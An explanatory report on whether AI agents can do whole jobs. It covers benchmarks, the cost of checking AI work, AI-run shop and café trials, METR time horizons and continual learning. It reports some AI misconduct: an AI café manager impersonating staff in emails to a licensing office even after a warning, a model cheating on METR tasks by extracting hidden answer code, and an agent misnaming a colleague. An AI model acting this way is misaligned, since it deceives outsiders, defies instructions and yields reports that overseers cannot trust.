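| GDPval | Self-contained computer tasks from 44 occupations | Experts consider the AI's work as good as an experienced professional's, or better | 83.0% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026); higher for GPT-5.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects in many file formats | As good as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it | 15.8% (July 2026) |
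| Epoch Automation Reports | Tasks from Epoch AI's own work | Epoch's requirements for its employees | 65% of requirements (October 2026); no model met the full standard (November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer tasks at several levels of difficulty | Overall benchmark score, as OpenAI reports it | 59.3% (September 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields | Varies by field; all-or-nothing in law and finance | 19.3% (November 2026) |

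## Why can AI do most tasks in a job and still not do the job?

Epoch AI has partly automated its basic charts, but it still needs people for most of its other work. Many employers may end up in the same position, because a job combines many tasks and AI becomes good at some of them much sooner than at others.

### Jobs as lists of tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor database that OpenAI used to choose GDPval's occupations. It covers about 1,000 occupations and 19,000 tasks, each specific to one occupation. O\*NET links similar tasks in different occupations through about 2,000 detailed work activities, which it groups into 332 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones. Researchers estimate how much AI could help with each task or activity, then combine the estimates into a score for each occupation.

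The best-known early study of this kind is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a person needs to do it by at least half without lowering the quality. Under this definition a person still does the task, so an occupation can be highly exposed even if AI could not replace anyone in it.

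*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used records of AI use instead of predictions. It drew on about 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, and used GPT-4o to match each one to O\*NET's intermediate activities. It classified the user's goal separately from the AI's action. For example, when someone asks how to fix a leaking tap, the user's goal is to repair the tap, but the chatbot only explains how. In 40% of conversations, the goals and the actions had no activity in common.

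Their applicability score for occupation i is

a_i = Σ_j [f_j ≥ 0.0005] · c_j · s_j · w_ij.

The bracket equals 1 if activity j makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. Here c_j is the completion rate, s_j is the share of conversations in which Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w_ij is the activity's importance to the occupation. The researchers calculate the score once for goals and once for actions, then average the two.

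Suppose an occupation has two equally important activities. Copilot completes 80% of requests for the first and can handle a moderate part of it in half of the conversations, while almost nobody uses Copilot for the second. The occupation's score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, but this does not mean AI can do a fifth of the job. The users of a free chatbot may not have been doing that job at all, and Tomlinson and colleagues say their scores are better for ranking occupations than as absolute amounts. They also found that Copilot could help people with a larger part of their work than it could perform itself.

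### The weakest link

An exposure score adds up activities, but many jobs require all of them to go right. Suppose a job has twenty activities and an AI does each one correctly 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the AI gets all twenty right only 36% of the time (0.95^20). To get all twenty right 95% of the time, it would have to do each one correctly 99.7% of the time.

An AI with an average success rate of 95% across a job's twenty parts would finish the whole job about 36% of the time if its failures were independent, but failures are seldom fully independent. If a single cause, such as a misread instruction, ruins all twenty parts together, the AI could finish the job as often as 95% of the time. If it does nineteen parts perfectly and always fails at the twentieth, it never finishes the job.

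Noticing mistakes makes a large difference. An AI that catches and corrects half of its errors ends up with a success rate of 97.5% on each part, and gets all twenty parts right 60% of the time. People make mistakes too, and good workers are probably reliable in large part because they catch them.

### The cost of checking

An employer can have a person catch the AI's failures, but that takes time. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, checking the AI's version takes r hours, and the AI's work is acceptable with probability p. If the person redoes unacceptable work from scratch, the expected human time is

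r + (1 − p)h.

The expected time is less than h only if r < p·h. With h = 7 and r = 1.5, it is 5.0 hours at p = 0.5, which saves two hours. At p = 0.16, roughly the best result on the Remote Labor Index, it is 7.4 hours, so the employer would do better without the AI. The break-even point is p = 1.5/7, or about 21%.

Patwardhan and colleagues did this calculation for GDPval, where experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the experts. But after the researchers allowed for the time experts spent reviewing and redoing that work, an expert with GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as one without it. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, made the expert slower.

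The person could also ask the AI to try again until the work is acceptable. That takes r/p hours of checking on average, which is 3.0 hours at p = 0.5 and 9.4 hours at p = 0.16. The break-even point stays the same. But this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and a model that cannot transcribe music will fail every time.

The calculation may be unfair to AI because it leaves out the time employers often spend checking human work. It also assumes that bad work has to be redone completely. If the person can repair it in two hours on average, the expected time at p = 0.16 falls from 7.4 hours to 3.2. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 products that had lost to a human's, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", so much of the losing work may have needed little or no repair.

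Errors that the reviewer misses offset the savings from AI. At p = 0.9, AI saves nearly five hours per task. If the reviewer misses one in ten of the bad products, one task in a hundred is delivered with an error, and the saving disappears if each such error costs as much as 500 hours of work. About 3% of GPT-5's losing products were catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

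### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Better models raise p, but a person who checks everything still spends r hours on each task. Even if the AI is instant and its work is always acceptable, the person can get through at most h/r times as many tasks, or 4.7 times as many in the example.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this limit. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether the result was good. Economic growth therefore eventually depends on how much work people can check. The theory fits the order in which people adopted AI products, starting with those whose output a user can judge in seconds, such as a chat response, a picture or a few lines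 of code.

Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage to get worse. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, so firms that automate entry-level jobs will have fewer experts later. Competition also encourages firms to release unchecked work, because they keep the gains while others bear some of the risk.

Using AI to check AI could relieve the shortage, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was too lenient, which supports the warning. Formal mathematics is an exception, because Lean can check millions of lines of proof without a person reading them. Employers also don't check everything a trusted worker does. If an AI built up a long enough record on one kind of work, they could check only a small sample of it, and r would fall. The shortage is therefore likely to be worst where AI has no such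 record and mistakes take a long time to show.

### What a task list leaves out

A task list might include preparing a budget report but leave out that the manager wants it because an office may close, that one department's figures always arrive late, and that someone should warn the head of the office before the meeting. Workers have to find out what is wanted, learn things the firm has never written down, coordinate with colleagues and handle cases that the instructions don't cover.

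The GDPval experiment with less context measured a small part of this. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 had trouble working out what was missing.

*TheAgentCompany*, a 2024 test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, simulated a small software company with internal websites, a chat system, and colleagues played by language models. The best agent in the first results completed 24% of 175 tasks. One agent could not find the person it needed to ask, so it gave another user that person's name.

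Someone also has to answer for the result. An accountant who approves false figures can lose a job or a licence, but an AI has neither, so the responsibility falls on a person or a company. Better models do not solve this problem by themselves, but a firm could guarantee an AI's work for a fee, and Catalini and colleagues expect such guarantees to become a business.

### AI in charge of a shop

In several trials, an AI has held a whole role for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Staff from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI, refilled the fridge.

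The agent was good at finding suppliers, and it refused requests for harmful goods. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent.

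Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported a second phase that December, in which newer models ran the shop with better tools. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80% but approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

The agents still had poor judgment in unusual situations. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing the system in their newsroom persuaded an agent to give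 away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like a friend than a business.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude models, a three-year lease in San Francisco, a $100,000 budget and a credit card, as NDTV's *Andon Market* reports. Luna opened a shop selling games, tote bags and books about AI, and early on it ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

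In August, Luna, an AI store manager, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. People reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). A month later, an SFGate article shared in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

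Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, with human baristas and an AI manager called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It was much worse at daily ordering. It sometimes bought too much bread, and sometimes ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs thinks it did this because earlier orders had dropped out of its context window.

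*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs's account, which adds that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing office, and did so again under another name after being told to stop.

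After its first few weeks, the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of goods. It had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, although much of the money went on one-time setup costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). By November it was still not profitable. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the model's token costs equalled or exceeded its sales revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

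The losses are hard to interpret because no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison. New cafés often lose money, and Andon Labs set this one up to find failures in AI agents, not to make a profit. The individual mistakes are better evidence, because a competent manager might choose a bad location but would not buy eggs that nobody could cook or impersonate a colleague after a warning.

### Reorganising the work around AI

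Copying an existing job may be the wrong test, since firms can change the work to suit AI. Anthropic did this in the second phase of its shop experiment. It required the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and gave custom clothing to a separate agent. The company says these procedures were among its most effective changes, and the division of roles probably helped too. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers also took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because organisations had to change their procedures.

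Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" structure, in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people check it and take responsibility. An AI in that arrangement does not meet the standard of doing a job without human correction, but it could still greatly reduce the number of jobs. With h = 7, r = 1.5 and p = 0.9, each task needs 2.2 hours of human time instead of seven. If demand for the work stayed the same, a firm could produce the same amount with less than a third of the staff.

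## Can AI keep long work on course, and how reliably?

In long work, later decisions depend on earlier ones, so an agent that handles single steps well can still go wrong over a whole project, as Mona did with the Stockholm café's orders. The best-known measure of how well AI handles longer work is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

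In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR first timed skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

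An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted to that AI. The 50% horizon, h, is the length at which p = 0.5. The left side is then zero, so h = 2^(α/β), and the formula becomes

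log(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h/t).

Halving the length of a task therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^β.

An AI with a 12-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks in METR's suite that take a skilled person 12 hours. Agents are typically several times as fast as people on the tasks they complete, so the AI itself works for less than 12 hours.

It also can't necessarily do 12 hours of an employee's work. The people METR times are new to each project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the code would often need less time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

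### From 50 minutes to a working week

The first version of the paper put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later estimates rose faster. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

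| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few tasks hard enough to separate the best models. The human times for the longest tasks were also often guesses. In its January account of the suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

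Cotra therefore puts more weight on what Opus 4.6 did than on the 12-hour figure. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Cotra guessed it would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the suite could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

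Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be from about 5 to 28 hours. If the error is the same for every task, it multiplies all the horizons equally and leaves their growth rate unchanged. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would change the growth rate.

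### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones.

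*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier estimates, since at that rate a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by early September, when OpenAI released Astra. But the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

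For the update, METR also tested models on work that a program cannot score. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its staff rated. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the best designs were probably close to useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

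METR now also tests very capable models on a few difficult tasks. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Five tasks can show that a model can do something difficult, but they are too few to support a curve like the one fitted to a suite of hundreds.

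### Twice as long is not always twice as hard

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, that can rise steeply at some task lengths and slowly at others.

The curve was close to a straight line at most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their two new models by predicting results on families of tasks withheld from the fitting. Both models did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy.

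Much of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the finding gives little reason to doubt the recent growth, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. When they estimated each AI's general ability on the suite without converting it to time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where the hours and minutes are misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the old suite, and METR's newest estimates depend on such tasks.

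Outside software, how long a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite research by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant work. Project length was also a poor predictor on the Remote Labor Index. An AI that can complete a week-long programming task may still fail at a ten-minute task in another job.

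### How long a task can AI do reliably?

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. The simplest way to estimate a horizon for a higher success rate is to assume that failure is equally likely in every minute of a task. The probability of success then halves with each additional stretch of length h:

p = 2^(−t/h), which gives t = h log₂(1/p).

For a 12-hour horizon, 80% reliability would require tasks of no more than 12 × 0.322 = 3.9 hours, and 99% reliability would require tasks of no more than 12 × 0.0145 = 0.17 hours, or about 10 minutes.

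*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for an 80% success rate.

| Success rate | 12-hour horizon, constant failure rate | GPT-5, constant failure rate | GPT-5, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
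| 99% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | None published |

GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some short tasks are too hard for the model, which lowers its success rate at short lengths, and some long tasks are easy for it, which keeps the rate up at long lengths. If all its failures were slips that accumulated over time, it would almost always succeed at short tasks.

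METR's logistic curve relates a model's odds of success to the length of the task. The 50% and 80% horizons estimated for GPT-5 imply a slope (β) of about 0.56, so halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Extended to 99% reliability, the curve gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 30 seconds. A model with the same slope and a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of about seven hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes.

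The figures for 99% are extrapolations, and METR declines to publish its own. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. Even so, the 99% horizon would have to double several more times before a model could do a day's work at that reliability.

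### What happens on a second attempt

A 50% success rate could mean that an AI has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the other half. GPT-5 was between the two. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result six times in a row.

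The pattern holds for other AIs. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. Under METR's formula, with independent attempts, the figure would have been about 60%.

This consistency makes AI easier to manage. An employer who finds out which tasks an agent always gets right can assign it those and keep the others for people. The consistency also means that retrying a failed task often won't help. Opus 4.6 was less consistent on the longest software tasks, where it solved 10 of the 19 only some of the time. A second attempt is more useful there, if someone can recognise a good result.

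These figures come from separate attempts, each started in a fresh copy of the task's environment. A job has no such reset, so a wrong entry in an agent's notes on Monday could spoil its work for the rest of the week. METR's horizon does not measure that risk. METR also does not count a series of short tasks as a long one. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once.

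Cotra points out that very long projects can be divided. Several people could not usefully share the hour-long task of debugging a single failing test, but they could work in parallel on different parts of a month-long software project. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, a manager agent might be able to run a project of any size by assigning the parts to others. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked somewhat like this. But Cotra doubts that this approach will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that understanding might take two months.

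### Assignments inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, compares METR's kind of task with the work OpenAI's staff give to agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

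On METR's suite, the best models succeed about 50% of the time on tasks that take people a working week. On OpenAI's own research tasks, agents had about the same success rate on tasks that take two to four hours. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, and the human times may not be comparable. But METR's warnings about context and messy work give reason to expect a difference in this direction.

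*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger difference at 80% reliability. Faisal reports that Naam calculated a horizon for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam concludes that such extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do at work.

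The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam estimated METR horizons for these models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which could matter a lot at the 80% success level. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if a quarter were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. But OpenAI's 46% does not depend on Naam's conversion, and it also suggests that METR's horizons are much too long for ordinary research work.

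### Staying within permission

Reliability also has to include following the rules, because an agent can produce the right result in a way its employer would not allow. An accountant who makes the books balance by altering the records has not done the job, but a test that checks only the final total would miss the problem.

METR checks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

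The cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to interpret, because the result depended heavily on which attempts METR identified as cheating and how it counted them. For an employer, an attempt that breaks the rules may be worse than an ordinary failure, because it can produce work that looks finished. Someone then has to examine how the agent did the work, which usually takes more effort than noticing that work is unfinished.

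Rare violations also add up when agents do a lot of work. An agent that broke a rule in one task out of 200 would comply 99.5% of the time, but a company that gave it 1,000 tasks a week would have about five violations a week. Telling an agent to stop may not be enough. At the Stockholm café, Mona kept impersonating employees after a warning. METR's rates do not show how often agents would break rules in an office, because the prompts in a test can affect how much a model cheats.

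## Can AI learn a job while doing it?

A new employee usually needs a lot of help in the first week and much less after six months. By then the employee knows which client reads only the first page, which supplier's invoices are often wrong and what the manager will send back. A language model doing the same job has the same weights after six months as on the first day, so unless the scaffold saved something, the model handles the hundredth expense claim without any information from the earlier ones.

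Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience during use, without losing earlier knowledge. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) breaks it into three requirements: an agent has to keep what it learned after time has passed and it has done other work, revise it when circumstances change, and apply it to tasks unlike the original one. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which reflects a failure to meet the first requirement.

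### Patel's argument

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that models' inability to learn on the job is the main obstacle to replacing workers. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these jobs. The models were capable enough to be useful, but he could not give them feedback that lasted. Within a session, a model's suggestions improved after he rewrote a few bad paragraphs. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his style.

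Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next one gets written instructions about what went wrong. Nobody would learn the instrument that way, however good the instructions became. Patel's human editors, by contrast, improved by noticing many small things about the audience and their own work.

Two Anthropic researchers told Patel that existing methods could automate white-collar work within five years, given enough data on each task. But Patel expected that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Patel put an even chance on AI learning on the job as well as a human by 2032. By December 2025, Patel expected laboratories to release early versions of this ability in 2026, with human-level learning perhaps another 5 to 10 years away.

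Patel also noted, in a passage that *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes, that developers pay heavily to train models in advance on web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The first claim seems too strong, because a developer can train a skill once and copy it to every user, which may be cheaper than having each copy learn it separately.

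The essay's evidence is one person's experience with the models of early 2025. In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler calls the problem a "skill issue", meaning that Patel was not using the tools fully. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on the essay, agreed that learning on the job was valuable but thought something else usually limited AI. He pointed out that models did worse at software engineering than people given only three hours, who had little time to benefit from learning. That comparison is now out of date, since the best models complete some week-long software tasks. As models' other weaknesses shrink, their inability to learn on the job probably accounts for more of what they still can't do.

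### What an agent can use instead

The simplest substitute is a long context window. It keeps the exact wording of every instruction and correction, and the model can use all of it at once. But an agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in two working weeks. The operator also pays for the model to process that history repeatedly, though caching reduces the price.

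Written notes, such as those in OpenAI's Codex, take up less space, but anything the agent doesn't record is lost. Claude Code often undid improvements it had worked out with Patel because its summary left out the reasons for them. Notes also work badly for skills that people can't put into words, such as judging when a video cut feels too slow.

With retrieval, the scaffold stores far more records than the context window can hold and searches them when needed. Nothing has to be discarded, but the right record has to be found when it is relevant. An agent that has forgotten that a client has special payment terms has no reason to search for them. Automatic searches help, but they tend to return records that look similar to the current task, and the useful precedent may look different.

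Stored skills are procedures or short programs that an agent writes after finishing a task and later reuses. Google Research's *ReasoningBank* describes a web-browsing agent whose early rules were simple reminders, such as one to look for page links. After more tasks, the agent wrote rules that combined several checks and warned against particular mistakes.

A stored skill can also lower performance when it is used on the wrong tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gave agents 12 rounds of code repairs from recurring families of tasks. With the skills held fixed, a skill that helped on some tasks could raise or lower overall performance, depending on which tasks could retrieve it. *ContinualSkillBench* reports that stronger models benefit more reliably from maintaining skills, and that skills can become too long or too specific to reuse.

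Finally, a developer can periodically retrain the model on records of its work. This changes the weights, so in principle it can teach things that notes cannot express. In another comment on Patel's essay, a contributor to the *AI 2027* forecast predicts that weekly and then daily updates will gradually develop into continuous learning. With less frequent updates, the agent repeats a mistake until the next training run. It is also unlikely to learn much about a particular office unless that office supplies the data and gets its own version of the model.

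### How well do the substitutes work?

A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate learning from prior ability by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. If the average scores are r_with and r_without, and the highest possible score is r_max, the gain is

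(r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without).

A system that scores 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60.

The benchmark covers six areas, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Table and column names are obscure, and prices are in a mix of cents and dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

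| Way of keeping experience | Model | Gain | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad the model maintains | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
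| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad the model maintains | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping everything in context worked about as well as the more elaborate methods, or better, and no system achieved much more than a quarter of the possible improvement. In a task about medical studies, agents gained almost nothing and seemed to be misled by chance correlations. On the first problem after each change in conditions, GPT-5.4 with its full history did little better than when it started fresh. It gained mostly by learning each new version of a task and carried little over from one version to the next.

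These tasks are only tens of problems long, which favours keeping the full history. The history of six months of work would not fit in the context window, so the results don't show that notes are a poor choice for a long job. The models tested also date from April 2026 or earlier.

*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with memory on sequences of coding, research and language tasks. In the controlled sequences, an agent could reuse a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from an earlier task in a later one. The ordinary sequences didn't guarantee this, and they hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. The controlled sequences did so more clearly. On ordinary sequences and on new tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

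The test most like an ordinary job is the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments in which later ones draw on earlier ones, and an agent has to satisfy every item on an assignment's checklist before it gets the next. In one task, an agent maintaining a computer chip compares two versions of the chip's design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the older version, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers.

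Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, had the best result. With feedback and one resubmission after a failure, it passed 85.8% of first assignments and 47.7% of assignments overall, and completed 23.3% of the ladders. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would have nearly the same overall results, passing 46% of assignments and completing 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the ladders. The fall after the first assignment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5 failed to learn. Later assignments have longer checklists, so a steady pass rate could reflect some learning. The exam's developers note that isolating the effect of learning would require a comparison in which the agent's memory is reset before each task.

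The scaffold also affected scores in the *Continual Learning Exam*. Under the same rules, six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in a scaffold called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another, OpenClaw. A scaffold also carries out the model's actions and controls what it reads, so better memory may explain only part of the difference.

### Why not update the weights?

Another approach is to train the model on each day's work, but this may cause catastrophic forgetting. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on a second task could overwrite what it had learned from the first, because both tasks use the same weights.

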